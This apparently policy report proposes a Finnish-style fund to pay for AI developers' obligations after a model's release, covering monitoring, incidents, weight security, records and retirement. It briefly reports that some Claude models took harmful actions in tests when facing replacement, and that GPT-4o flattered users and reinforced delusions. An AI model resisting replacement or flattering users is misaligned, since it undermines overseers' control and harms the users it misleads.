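# A levy-funded reserve for AI developers' long-term obligations, on the model of Finland's nuclear waste fund

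## Why obligations that outlast a company need money set aside

Finland's National Nuclear Waste Management Fund is a state fund that holds money for disposing of nuclear waste and dismantling nuclear plants. The companies that produce the waste pay into it while they operate, so that the work can go ahead even if they later fail. In law, each company's yearly payment is the difference between what it must hold in the fund and what it already holds there, though people often describe the payment as a levy on electricity. Developers of AI models also take on work that continues after they release a model, such as monitoring its use, guarding it against theft and eventually retiring it. The Finnish arrangement is one possible way to make sure the money for this work exists.

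A nuclear plant brings in money from the day it starts selling electricity, but much of the cost of its waste comes long afterwards. Finland's first power reactor, Loviisa 1, came online in 1977, and *Nuclear Energy in Finland* (Penttinen, 2025) gives the end of 2050 as the limit of the plant's current licence. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), the last canister of Finnish spent fuel should go underground in the 2120s, some seventy years after Loviisa's licence runs out.

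That is a long time to rely on a company. Finland's Fennovoima shows how much a nuclear venture can change in twelve years. A consortium of 67 companies led by the German utility E.On formed it to build a new plant, and the government gave its approval in principle in 2010. As Penttinen recounts, E.On left in 2012, a Russian supplier took a 34% share soon after, and the construction contract ended in 2022 following Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Fennovoima never ran a reactor, so it left no spent fuel behind.

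Even a company that survives may not have the cash to meet its obligations. Accountants record a future clean-up cost as a provision, a balance-sheet entry acknowledging that the company owes something, but this does not set any money aside. The company's assets may be hard to sell, such as a turbine hall, and it may have legally paid out its profits as dividends decades earlier. Some Finnish power companies are not even meant to build up profits. Under what Finns call the Mankala model, industrial firms and utilities jointly own a plant and buy its electricity at cost. Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), which owns three of the country's five reactors, works this way.

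Suppose a company owes 500 million euros' worth of clean-up work and has 200 million euros in assets when the work falls due. A court can order it to pay the full sum, but it can pay only 200 million. Either the public pays the other 300 million or the work is not done. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay what it owes because the debt exceeds its assets or because the company no longer exists. The limit on what a company can pay also affects its decisions long before the work falls due. If the owners expect to lose no more than 200 million, they gain little from a design that would cut the clean-up cost from 500 million to 400 million, even if the design is cheap.

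Financial assurance is the general name for arrangements that secure money in advance for a future obligation, such as a fund, a bond, a guarantee or an insurance policy. In each case, somebody commits the money while the company can still afford it.

Money set aside for these obligations needs to be ring-fenced, meaning kept legally separate so that the company, its creditors and the government cannot use it for anything else. If a company saved the money in its own bank account, its other creditors would claim their share in a bankruptcy, just when the money was needed. If the company instead paid the state through an ordinary tax, the government could spend the receipts on something else and leave its successors to meet the obligations without the money. The Finnish fund therefore operates outside the state budget, but this weakens oversight. When the State Audit Office (2004) examined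 the fund, it noted a complaint from parliament's Finance Committee that parliament was not getting adequate information about off-budget funds.

### Planned work and accidents

The cost of planned work, which is certain to be needed, is easily confused with the cost of compensation for accidents, which may never happen.

Burying spent fuel is planned work. Nobody doubts that Finland will have to do it, and engineers can estimate how much there is. World Nuclear News puts the job at about 3,300 canisters. The final price is uncertain, sometimes highly so, but because the work is known to be needed, a company can save towards an estimate and correct it as it learns more.

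Setting money aside does not suit accidents. In a hypothetical case, an accident has a one in a hundred chance of happening over a plant's life and would cost 10 billion euros. The expected cost is 100 million euros, but a reserve of that size would cover only 1 per cent of the damage if the accident happened. A reserve of 10 billion would cover all of it, but in 99 cases out of 100 the money would be tied up unnecessarily. Insurance works better because an insurer collects modest premiums from many operators and pays out to the few who need it.

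Insurance loses that advantage when the work is planned, because every customer will claim. Each premium then has to match the full cost of the work plus the insurer's overheads, so the operator might as well save the money itself. An outsider can still usefully cover the risk that the company becomes insolvent before it has finished saving, which calls for a guarantee.

The Finnish fund covers only planned work. According to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment (2024), which supervises it, the fund collects money in case the state becomes liable for future nuclear waste management costs, and its assets cover the remaining waste work and the dismantling of existing nuclear facilities. Victims of a reactor accident would have to claim under Finland's separate nuclear liability rules and the insurance behind them.

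### Who pays into the Finnish fund, and how much it holds

The fund is based on the Nuclear Energy Act, which parliament adopted in 1987 to replace a 1957 atomic energy law. For most purposes, the fund has had three payers. Fortum, a listed energy company, pays for its two reactors at Loviisa on the south coast, and TVO pays for its three at Olkiluoto in the south-west. VTT, a technical research centre, pays for a single 250-kilowatt research reactor on a university campus near Helsinki, which ran from 1962 to 2015. That reactor is tiny compared with the power reactors, which have a combined capacity of 4,394 megawatts, but VTT must still pay because the duty comes from having produced waste, regardless of the size of the business.

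Finland requires the money up front however unlikely the payer is to fail, even from companies that are about as solid as private payers get. TVO's owners include some of Finland's largest industrial companies and more than a hundred municipal electricity companies. Finnish Energy's *Safely in the ancient bedrock* (2023) put the Finnish state's stake in Fortum at 51%.

Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review* reports that the economy ministry recently brought Posiva into the system as its fourth participant. TVO and Fortum set up Posiva to build and run Onkalo, the underground repository at Olkiluoto for their spent fuel. Its entry has added little new money so far, because the ministry opened Posiva's holding in 2025 by moving assets from the holdings of its two owners.

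Finland's nuclear waste fund had a balance sheet of about 3.0 billion euros at the end of 2025, down from about 3.1 billion a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's June 2026 statement on the fund's accounts. The balance was about 2.8 billion at the end of 2023. At the end of 2014 it was 2.4 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Finland's waste fund grows to €2.4 billion*. All of this money is held as security for waste costs. A separate research fund collects money each year and distributes it as grants, which totaled about 8.2 million euros in 2025.

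Finland's nuclear waste fund shrank in 2025 even though it made a profit of about 99.5 million euros. The fund is supposed to match the cost of the work that remains, so the amount required rises as new waste is produced and falls as work is finished. The ministry mentions that surpluses were returned to the companies during the year, which presumably explains the fall. It also states that the assets cover all the estimated costs of managing the waste that has built up so far. The fund is only as adequate as that estimate, and fuel that the reactors have yet to burn will add to the cost.

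The fund's task, as the ministry describes it, is to hold the money Finland would need if the companies proved unable to look after the waste. Normally, the companies pay for the work themselves. As they invest in final disposal, their share of the liabilities in the fund goes down, and they get their money back as they finish the job. If all goes well, the state never has to draw on the fund. The State Audit Office described the fund as collecting money during a plant's life to cover the future cost of waste management. That is true, but it can encourage a common misunderstanding, that the fund normally pays the contractors who dig the tunnels.

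### How far Onkalo has come

The Finnish fund has to last so long because of Onkalo, a network of tunnels about 400 metres down in the bedrock, where Posiva will seal spent fuel in canisters and leave it permanently. Excavation began in 2004, and Euronews (2026) puts the cost at 1 billion euros. The government granted a construction licence in 2015, and Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021.

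The review took longer than planned. The economy ministry first asked the nuclear safety regulator, STUK, for an opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to June 2026. STUK published a favourable assessment that August. The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026, and it runs to the end of 2070. Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) calls it the world's first licence for the final disposal of spent nuclear fuel. Posiva is responsible for carrying out the project safely, while TVO and Fortum are responsible for its finances, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026).

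Even with a licence, Posiva still has to complete its commissioning tests, and STUK has to inspect the facility, before any real fuel goes underground. In its annual report for 2025, Posiva described the underground construction as mostly complete. It had also finished a trial run in the encapsulation plant, where staff sealed non-radioactive copies of fuel elements into four full-size canisters. The company was then aiming to be ready for disposal during 2026, but by October it was giving no detailed schedule.

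Posiva's own documents indicate that Onkalo will close later than around 2100, the date many accounts give. An early Posiva study, *Cost estimate of Olkiluoto disposal facility for spent nuclear fuel*, put the end of disposal work in 2130. In its statement on the new licence, the company said production would last more than a hundred years. Current reporting has disposal continuing until the 2120s, followed by backfilling and closure.

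Posiva plans to dispose of at most 60 canisters a year, and at that rate 3,300 canisters would take 55 years. The schedule is nearly twice as long, presumably because the repository has to wait for fuel. Spent fuel can sit in temporary storage for up to fifty years before burial, and some of it does not exist yet. The early study expected only about 15 canisters a year after 2080. A company's promise to pay is worth least in these last few decades, when the work is slow, some of it is for reactors that stopped earning revenue long before, and the present licence has expired.

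Responsibility for the fuel passes to the state only after the repository closes. By then Posiva must also have specified and stored the essential data about the disposal operations for the state to use. Money alone would be of little use to the state if it did not know what was in the tunnels.

### The new Nuclear Energy Act

The 1987 Act came into force on 1 March 1988, and parliament has since amended it about thirty times. In June 2026 parliament passed a new Nuclear Energy Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the reform concerns the licensing of new plants, and the funding principles remain. The commerce committee's report on the bill, *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (Talousvaliokunta, 2026), describes the provisions on managing nuclear waste and preparing for its costs as corresponding to those in the old Act.

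The organisations that pay into the fund may change more than its rules do. Talousvaliokunta observes that new operators and business models are entering the industry, partly because of small modular reactors. For nearly forty years the fund has dealt with two large utilities and a research centre. A young company with one product and impatient investors would test it more. The new law also requires operators of facilities that recover uranium from ore to provide collateral in case they neglect their waste duties. Collateral means guarantees or pledged assets that the state can turn into cash if a company does not pay.

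### The question for AI

An AI developer earns money from a model while customers use it, but some of its duties continue after the customers have left. For example, it may have to keep the model's weights secure, since anyone who holds these numbers, which are learned in training and make up the model, can run it. If the developer has failed by then, it may be unable to pay for that security. Finland's rules for funding such long-term obligations in the nuclear industry are existing law, and so is Sweden's alternative, a fixed charge on each kilowatt-hour. For AI, there are published proposals for insurance, guarantee schemes and superfunds, which are pools of industry money for harm that the responsible company cannot pay for. Nobody appears to have published a full proposal for an AI fund on the Finnish model, with a confirmed estimate of each developer's remaining obligations and a yearly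 top-up to match. The application of those features to AI is therefore original to this report, and no legislature or regulator has endorsed it.

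## What an AI developer still owes after a model is released

Finland's nuclear waste fund secures the costs of the remaining waste work and of dismantling the companies' plants. AI developers have no equivalent list of what they owe after a model's release. Their duties come from several laws, a voluntary code and a handful of company promises, none of which requires a developer to set money aside.

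A fund could pay for seven kinds of work. Someone has to monitor how people use the model, handle incidents, fix or withdraw the model if it proves unsafe, guard its weights against theft, and keep records for regulators and courts. When the service ends, someone may also have to help users who depend on the model, and to preserve or delete the weights.

### Which rules apply, and from when

Most of the binding duties come from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It covers high-risk systems, which are AI products for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure. It also covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which other companies can build into their own products. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic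 arithmetic steps), but its developer can argue for an exception.

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other EU safety law covers, such as a medical device. Most systems that reach the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

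The postponement leaves some doubt about whether the monitoring duties already apply. It covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their main requirements, but the articles on monitoring and incident reporting are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, treats those articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems in certain products. They are hard to put into practice until the definition of a high-risk system applies. The European Commission also has until September 2027 to publish its guidance on monitoring plans, so companies will probably treat late 2027 as the real start of these duties.

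The rules for general-purpose models got no such delay. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

The code of practice sets out in detail how a developer can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Most of the duties after release are in the code's chapter on safety and security, which the Commission says is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

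### Monitoring use and handling incidents

Post-deployment monitoring means tracking how a released model is used and what harm it does, and acting on the findings. The amended EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime", but does not set a number of years (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

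The code asks more of developers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, they should collect feedback from users, pay outsiders who find flaws, monitor code repositories and social media, and log use in ways that protect privacy. They should also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with minimal safety constraints. Free access can be expensive because the developer has to cover the cost of running the model.

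Most monitoring takes place while customers are still paying. Once a developer switches off a model that it alone hosts, there is no new use to monitor, though harm from earlier use may still come to light. The case for a reserve is therefore weaker for monitoring than for nuclear fuel disposal, which mostly happens after the income has stopped. The exception is when a developer fails while other companies are still running its model on their own servers. Each company can monitor its own customers, but none can monitor how the model is used across all of them.

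Deadlines for reporting incidents are firmer. Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. The developer of a high-risk system must report such an incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died and within two days if critical infrastructure is affected. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act requires reports "without undue delay". For the most advanced models, California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours.

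After reporting a fault, the developer of a high-risk system must investigate it, assess the risk and correct it. Until it has informed the authorities, the developer must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The investigation and repair cost more than the reporting, because they require a working copy of the model and engineers who know it.

The Act partly covers the case of a developer that has disappeared. A business using a high-risk system normally reports a serious incident to the developer first. If it cannot reach the developer, the business takes on the reporting duty itself. But a hospital or a bank usually cannot find out why somebody else's model failed. In an AI version of the Finnish fund, a successor operator, the body that carries out a failed company's remaining obligations, would investigate the failure.

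### Fixing or withdrawing a model

Under the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a developer that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall means getting the system back from the businesses using it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. These duties have no expiry date, so they last as long as a covered system is in use.

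A developer can easily switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but repairing the model may require retraining it, testing it again and helping customers adapt. A successor operator short of money or staff would probably switch the model off rather than repair it.

The duty to fix a system can also pass to another company. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's obligations. The original developer must still supply documents and technical access, unless the system was not originally high-risk and the developer clearly ruled out high-risk use. A fund would therefore have to track who currently owes what. Finland has a simpler task, because the company that produced the waste remains responsible for it until the state takes over.

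Enforcement is mostly designed for developers that are still in business. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, can fine developers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models. It can also add periodic penalties for each day of delay, but because these are capped at 5% of average daily income or turnover, they put little pressure on a company with no turnover.

### What open weights rule out

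Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The legal definition of a recall covers returning a system, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The developer cannot enforce any of these on people who already have the weights, though it can delete the official download page and warn users.

People who download a model can also change it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how others can make a model riskier by improving its capabilities or weakening its safeguards. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and somebody else could then override that training. The risk may be greater if the original model is highly capable or its weights are public. Some changes add risk by accident, when a legitimate improvement also makes the model more useful for causing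 harm.

The EU's legislators have accepted that a developer can do less after an open release. The Digital Omnibus banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and legislators expect developers to respond when users get round the safeguards. But in explaining the ban, the legislators ask only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and give open-source releases as an example.

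A successor operator could not recall an open-weight model, however much money it had. It could instead pay to track misuse, publish warnings or help likely victims defend themselves. These measures may be worthwhile, but the work has no end point, so nobody can say how much money would be enough. The most useful spending comes before release. Williams and colleagues expect governments will need to require original developers to reduce the risks from later modification, for instance by restricting what changes others can make. This is a proposal, and a reserve that pays out after release would do little to support it.

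### Guarding the weights against theft

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or limits on use. The AI Act therefore requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to keep an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. In practice this means restricting which staff can access the weights, protecting the buildings and servers, and watching for intruders.

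The Act gives no end date for this work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, protection under the code continues until the developer publicly releases the model or decommissions it. A model should count as decommissioned only once the developer has deleted the weights, because a thief could still run a copy left on a disk after the service is switched off.

Publishing a model's weights also ends the duty, because there is no longer anything to steal. If payments to the fund depended only on work the developer still had to do, a company could reduce its bill by publishing the weights, even though this would put the model beyond anyone's control. A fund for AI would need a separate rule for open releases, perhaps requiring developers to pay for some years of public monitoring.

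The cost of guarding an old model also depends on whether its developer is still in business. A company that already protects its newest models can protect an old model's weights with the same defences at little extra cost. If the company closes, somebody has to pay for staff and secure premises just to protect the weights it leaves behind, and a reserve would have to cover that expense.

### Keeping records

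Record-keeping has the clearest time limits. Developers of high-risk systems must keep their technical documentation, quality-management documents and declarations of conformity available to regulators for 10 years after the system reaches the market. They must keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. Under the code, developers of general-purpose models keep model documentation for at least 10 years after release. For the most advanced models, they also keep records of their safety work for at least 10 years and incident reports for at least five.

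The 10-year documentation periods run from release, but models leave service quickly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 5 August 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Opus 4.1, exactly a year after the date in the model's name. A developer keeping records for ten years on a model with those dates would earn nothing from it in the last nine. The other models Anthropic retired in 2026 had been in service for between one and just over two years.

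The Act makes few provisions for a developer's failure. One requires each member state to decide how the documents for high-risk systems will remain available if a developer based there goes bankrupt or ceases its activity within the 10 years they must be kept. The Act does not specify who should pay for this. Developers of general-purpose models from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for 10 years. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

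Of these duties, record-keeping fits the Finnish approach best. The work is certain, it has a known end date, and another organisation can do it. Posiva has a similar duty to store its disposal data for the Finnish state.

Paper records may not be enough, however. Suppose a patient sues in 2034 over advice a model gave in 2027. The documents would show how the developer tested the model, but an expert might need to run it to find out how it responded to that kind of question. The required documents do not include the weights needed to run it. The AI Office can order some developers to retain data and documents while it checks their compliance, but it has to issue that order before the material is gone.

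### Helping users who depend on a model

Customers build software around particular models, and some people grow attached to them. The AI Act imposes no general duty on developers to keep a model running for these users. Apart from any promises in individual contracts, what they get when a model is retired depends mostly on company policy.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal reasons. Its own list includes shorter notice periods than the general promise would suggest. For example, on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its developer service on 14 January 2027. Some customers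 may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

Retiring a model can be hard, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 but brought it back for paying subscribers after a strong reaction (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). When OpenAI (2026) announced a second retirement for 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but on a service with 500 million daily users that would be half a million people. Business customers could keep using it inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page.

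Keeping an old model running may not be good for the people who want it. VentureBeat reported an argument that GPT-4o was especially prone to flattering its users and reinforcing their delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. On that view, a fund that paid to keep the model online would prolong that harm. Paying for notice, advice and help with moving to another model is easier to defend.

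Anthropic has gone further than other developers in keeping a retired model available. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit the company to doing the same for every future model. The cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number, so a compulsory reserve is poorly suited to funding indefinite service.

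### Preserving or deleting the weights

The last decision is what to do with the weights. The AI Act does not require developers to preserve or delete them after retirement, so a developer can normally choose.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on. It also promised a report on each model when its service ends, including an interview in which staff ask the model about its development and use and record any preferences it expresses. Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the plan as going beyond anything seen at other AI companies.

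Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping copies of its old models. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and retiring models more gently might make this less likely. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. The most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Not everyone will accept this last reason, but the models' value for research is enough to justify keeping a copy.

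The promise to keep the weights lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". That limit is reasonable, since a company cannot easily bind itself after it has gone. But if Anthropic closed, which is the kind of situation a nuclear waste fund is meant to cover, nobody would have a duty under this promise to keep the weights or pay for their security, and its creditors might see them as something to sell. OpenAI's retirement notices contain no commitment to keep or delete weights.

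A developer that wanted to delete a model completely would have to account for every working copy and backup, including any held by partners. Amazon and Google, for example, set their own retirement dates for the Claude models on their platforms, so a model can still be running there after Anthropic has retired it on its own platform. Even after deleting every known copy, a developer could not prove that nobody had stolen one earlier.

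### Do these duties really last for decades?

The case for a Finnish-style fund is strongest if developers' duties last much longer than their income. One reason to think they do is that an open-weight model on thousands of private computers can cause harm for as long as people find it useful.

Developers can also be sued years after a release. The EU's 2024 product liability directive, which covers software, normally ends the right to compensation 10 years after a product reaches the market, but it allows up to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The AI Act's 10-year rule would let a developer discard its records long before the last of those claims. Preserved weights need guarding for even longer, since Anthropic has promised to keep them for as long as the company exists.

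There are good arguments that these obligations are small. New models soon overtake old ones, and a thief has little reason to steal a model that is weaker than one available for free. Storing the weights is cheap compared with running the model for customers, and Anthropic described its own commitment to keep weights as a small and low-cost first step. A developer can also end most of the work by deleting every copy of the model, which leaves nothing to monitor, repair or guard.

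A model that can help somebody make a weapon can still do so after a better model appears, which weakens the argument from progress. The newer model may also have safeguards that the older one lacks. The older model's risk therefore depends on whether an attacker can get equal help elsewhere without those safeguards. That could happen within months or take many years, and nobody can reliably predict when.

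Only a small part of these duties lasts for decades. Most of the work that is certain to arise and that money can pay for falls within about 10 years of release. The longer duties are either fairly cheap, such as keeping records for late claims, or optional, such as guarding weights that the developer could have deleted. Open weights may pose the longest-lasting problem, but a reserve cannot solve it. A fund for AI would therefore look more like a 10-year reserve with a small long-term account than like Finland's fund, which covers work that runs into the next century.

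### A retired model compared with spent fuel

Spent nuclear fuel suits a fund because it is a physical object. Inspectors can count the canisters, and almost all of Finland's fuel will end up in one repository. Its radioactivity declines at a rate physicists can calculate, regardless of what people do. Nobody can make the fuel disappear, so every tonne eventually leads to a disposal cost.

A retired model is different from nuclear waste. Its weights are a file that anyone with access can copy perfectly, so inspectors can check the copies they know about but cannot rule out others. The risk from the model depends partly on what else is available, and may fall when a stronger open-weight model appears. It may also rise when someone finds a new way to misuse the model. Unlike a power company, an AI developer can remove most of its remaining obligations by deleting the model, provided that it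 has kept control of every copy.

A reactor also produces more waste to bury the more it runs, whereas a model's weights take up the same space however much the model is used. Monitoring and user support do grow with use, but the developer mostly pays for them while the model is in use. An AI fund would have to assess liabilities model by model, and sales would be a poor guide to how much work remained.

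Finnish companies' responsibility for their spent fuel ends when the repository is closed, and deletion of a model could serve a similar purpose for an AI fund. A developer could ask for its money back once an independent inspector had confirmed that it had deleted every known copy and handed over the records. This would be less certain than sealing a repository, because unknown copies might remain. The refund would also put pressure on developers to destroy models that courts and researchers might later need. To avoid this, the fund could let a developer transfer the last copy to a secure public archive, along with enough money to guard it for a fixed period. The AI Act does not provide for such an archive.

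The table below lists each duty and whether a successor operator could finish it without the original company, given enough money, the records and any copy of the weights it needed. The durations and legal bases come from the rules and policies above, and the last column is this report's own assessment.

| Obligation | Basis | How long it lasts | Can money discharge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a model that the developer hosts | AI Act; voluntary code for the most advanced models | While the model is in service | Yes, though sales normally pay for it |
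| Reporting and investigating incidents | AI Act; California and New York law | While the model is in use, plus time to investigate | Yes, with skilled staff and a working copy |
| Fixing or withdrawing a hosted model | AI Act | While the model is in use | Yes; switching it off is cheaper than repairing it |
| Recalling an open-weight model | The duty to recall high-risk systems exists, but the developer cannot enforce it on downloaded copies | As long as copies circulate | No; money can pay only for monitoring and warnings |
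| Guarding closed weights | AI Act for models with systemic risk; voluntary code | Until deletion or public release | Yes, for a fixed period; an indefinite duty has no final cost |
| Keeping documents for regulators | AI Act; voluntary code | 10 years from release for most documents | Yes |
| Keeping evidence for late lawsuits | No general rule beyond the periods above | Up to 25 years for some injuries in the EU | Yes, if someone preserves it in time |
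| Giving notice and helping users move | Company policy | Two weeks to six months | Yes |
| Keeping an old model available | Voluntary; Anthropic does so for Claude Opus 3 | No fixed period | Only for as long as the money lasts |
| Preserving the weights | Anthropic's voluntary promise | At least the lifetime of the company | Yes, for a fixed period and with a willing custodian |
| Deleting the weights | The developer's choice | A single task, plus checks | Yes for known copies; no for stolen or published ones |

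## Estimating what the obligations will cost

Before a fund can collect money for a developer's remaining duties, someone has to estimate their cost. Finland's nuclear companies estimate their own costs under sections 226 to 232 of the new Nuclear Energy Act, and the economy ministry checks their figures. Britain's experience with its old reactors suggests that even careful estimates like these can be much too low when the work is far in the future.

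### From a waste plan to a confirmed figure

Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026), the text of the Act as the Finnish parliament passed it, ties a company's cost estimate to its approved waste management plan. The company estimates the cost of the remaining measures in the plan, and the ministry confirms the total as the company's assessed liability. If the estimate were not tied to the plan, a company could lower its assessed liability by assuming a cheaper method, such as leaving its fuel in storage for another century.

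Besides canisters and tunnels, the law requires companies to include buildings and equipment that have become radioactive but are still in use, the future cost of running an organisation to do the work, and any official supervision they have to reimburse. These items are easy to forget while a company is healthy, because it already has managers, offices and a regulator. If the state took over the waste, it would have to pay for all of them.

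Every three years, the company sends the ministry an estimate for the current year and the next two, with rougher figures for the four years after that. It also reports the waste work it has done in the past three years and how that work affects the liability. New companies report every year until the ministry has confirmed their first figure, and companies return to yearly reports once they have started dismantling their plants and closing the repository.

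The company must use price and cost data that can be considered reliable, and raise its estimate by a reasonable amount to account for uncertainty. If it thinks a job will cost between 80 and 120 million euros, it cannot choose 80 million, and it should probably go above the midpoint of 100 million. The Act has no formula for how far above, though the government can add detailed rules by decree.

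When a company submits its first estimate, the ministry checks that the data and the calculation are correct, reliable and consistent with the waste plan. If the company fails to deliver an estimate even after a reminder, the ministry must get one from an independent expert or organisation, so the company cannot delay payment by withholding its estimate.

The ministry confirms the figures at the end of each three-year period, but it can revise them sooner if a company starts producing noticeably more waste, if planned work falls noticeably behind schedule, or if one company takes over another's responsibility. If the extra waste or the delay is substantial, the company must apply for the revision itself.

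The Act also allows temporary relief when a company's liability rises suddenly. Suppose the ministry provisionally put a company's liability for 2030 at 1,000 million euros, then confirmed it at 1,220 million. Because the increase is between 20% and 25%, the ministry may ignore part of it for two years when setting the amount the company must hold in the fund. The company can use a range of 20 to 100 million euros instead if that is better for it, so a rise from 100 million to 160 million would also qualify. The ministry cannot give this relief if the liability rose because the company did much less waste work than assumed.

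If costs rise by more than this because of an exceptional event or another special reason, the ministry may let the company pay the increase into the fund in equal parts over up to five years. The assessed liability still rises immediately, and the company has to provide more collateral until it has paid in full. This helps a company that could not pay a large bill at once, but if the company fails during those five years, the state has to rely on the collateral being worth enough to cover the unpaid amount.

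### Why Fortum reports two different figures

Money set aside today can earn a return before the work is due, so a company may be able to set aside less than the full cost. Discounting is how the amount is calculated. If a job will cost *C* in *t* years and the money earns a real return (a return above inflation) of *r* a year, the amount needed today is *C* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. A job costing 100 million euros in 50 years would need about 37 million today at a 2% return, but only 14 million at 4%. Nobody knows what investments will earn over the next 50 years, and a company that assumes 4% but earns 2% will have less than half the money it needs.

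Finland does not discount the assessed liability. Fortum's *Financials 2025* gives an undiscounted legal liability of 1,290 million euros for the Loviisa plant at the end of 2025. The figure is calculated as if dismantling would start at the beginning of the following year, although the plant can run until 2050. This approach makes sense for a fund that has to be ready for a company to fail at any time.

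The provision on Fortum's balance sheet was lower, at 1,153 million euros, because international accounting rules require it to discount future costs. Fortum attributes the gap of 137 million euros to the very long period over which it will spend the money. Discounting may not explain the whole gap, since the provision presumably uses a more realistic date for dismantling.

The balance sheet alone could give the wrong impression of how well funded the plant is. It shows a provision of 1,153 million euros and an equal share in the waste fund, because accounting rules do not let Fortum show a share larger than the provision. Fortum actually held 1,228 million euros in the fund. It had overfunded its obligations by 69 million euros under the accounting measure, but still had 62 million less than its assessed liability under the legal one.

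TVO's legal liability for Olkiluoto was 1,882 million euros at the end of 2025, down from 1,960 million a year earlier. Posiva took over responsibility for the cost of closing the repository and dismantling the encapsulation plant in 2025. Fortum reports that this transfer reduced its own liability, and it presumably explains at least part of TVO's fall too, so the fall need not mean that the work has become cheaper.

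An undiscounted estimate in today's prices still assumes that the fund's investments will keep up with the cost of the work. If engineers' wages rise by 3% a year while the fund earns 1%, the fund will gradually fall short of what the work costs. Finland deals with this by repeating the estimate and charging the companies for any increase, which works as long as they can still pay.

### How Britain's estimate nearly doubled

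The Nuclear Energy Agency, a forum of governments with nuclear expertise, compared funding arrangements in twelve countries, including Finland and Britain, in *Ensuring the Adequacy of Funding Arrangements for Decommissioning and Radioactive Waste Management* (2021). The study criticises the usual way of judging whether a fund has enough money, because the result tends to depend on the discount rate, which experts often choose ad hoc. The agency recommends adjusting the whole arrangement as new information arrives about costs, reactor lifetimes, investment returns and what the public wants.

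The agency's approach is sensible, but somebody has to pay when the new information is bad. In Britain it has mostly been the taxpayer.

The British government set up what is now the Nuclear Liabilities Fund in 1996, when it privatised the electricity company British Energy. The fund was to pay for decommissioning eight nuclear stations, seven of them with advanced gas-cooled reactors, a British design. According to the National Audit Office's *The decommissioning of the AGR nuclear power stations* (2022), the fund was meant to help eliminate taxpayers' exposure to these costs. The government put in £232 million at the start, and the stations' owners were supposed to build up the rest.

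British Energy ran into financial trouble six years later. The government rescued it and agreed to underwrite the cost of decommissioning, and the fund received a 64% interest in the company. The fund sold this interest for £2.3 billion in 2007 and £4.4 billion in 2009, when the French-owned EDF Energy bought British Energy. EDF became responsible for decommissioning the stations, but the government's guarantee remained.

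Meanwhile the estimated cost rose from £12.6 billion in 2004–05 to £23.5 billion by March 2021, or about 4% a year above inflation. Both figures are undiscounted and in 2020–21 prices, so neither inflation nor a change in the discount rate explains the increase. A fund that discounted its costs at 2%, assuming the work would not get more expensive, would have fallen steadily behind even if its investments had earned that 2%.

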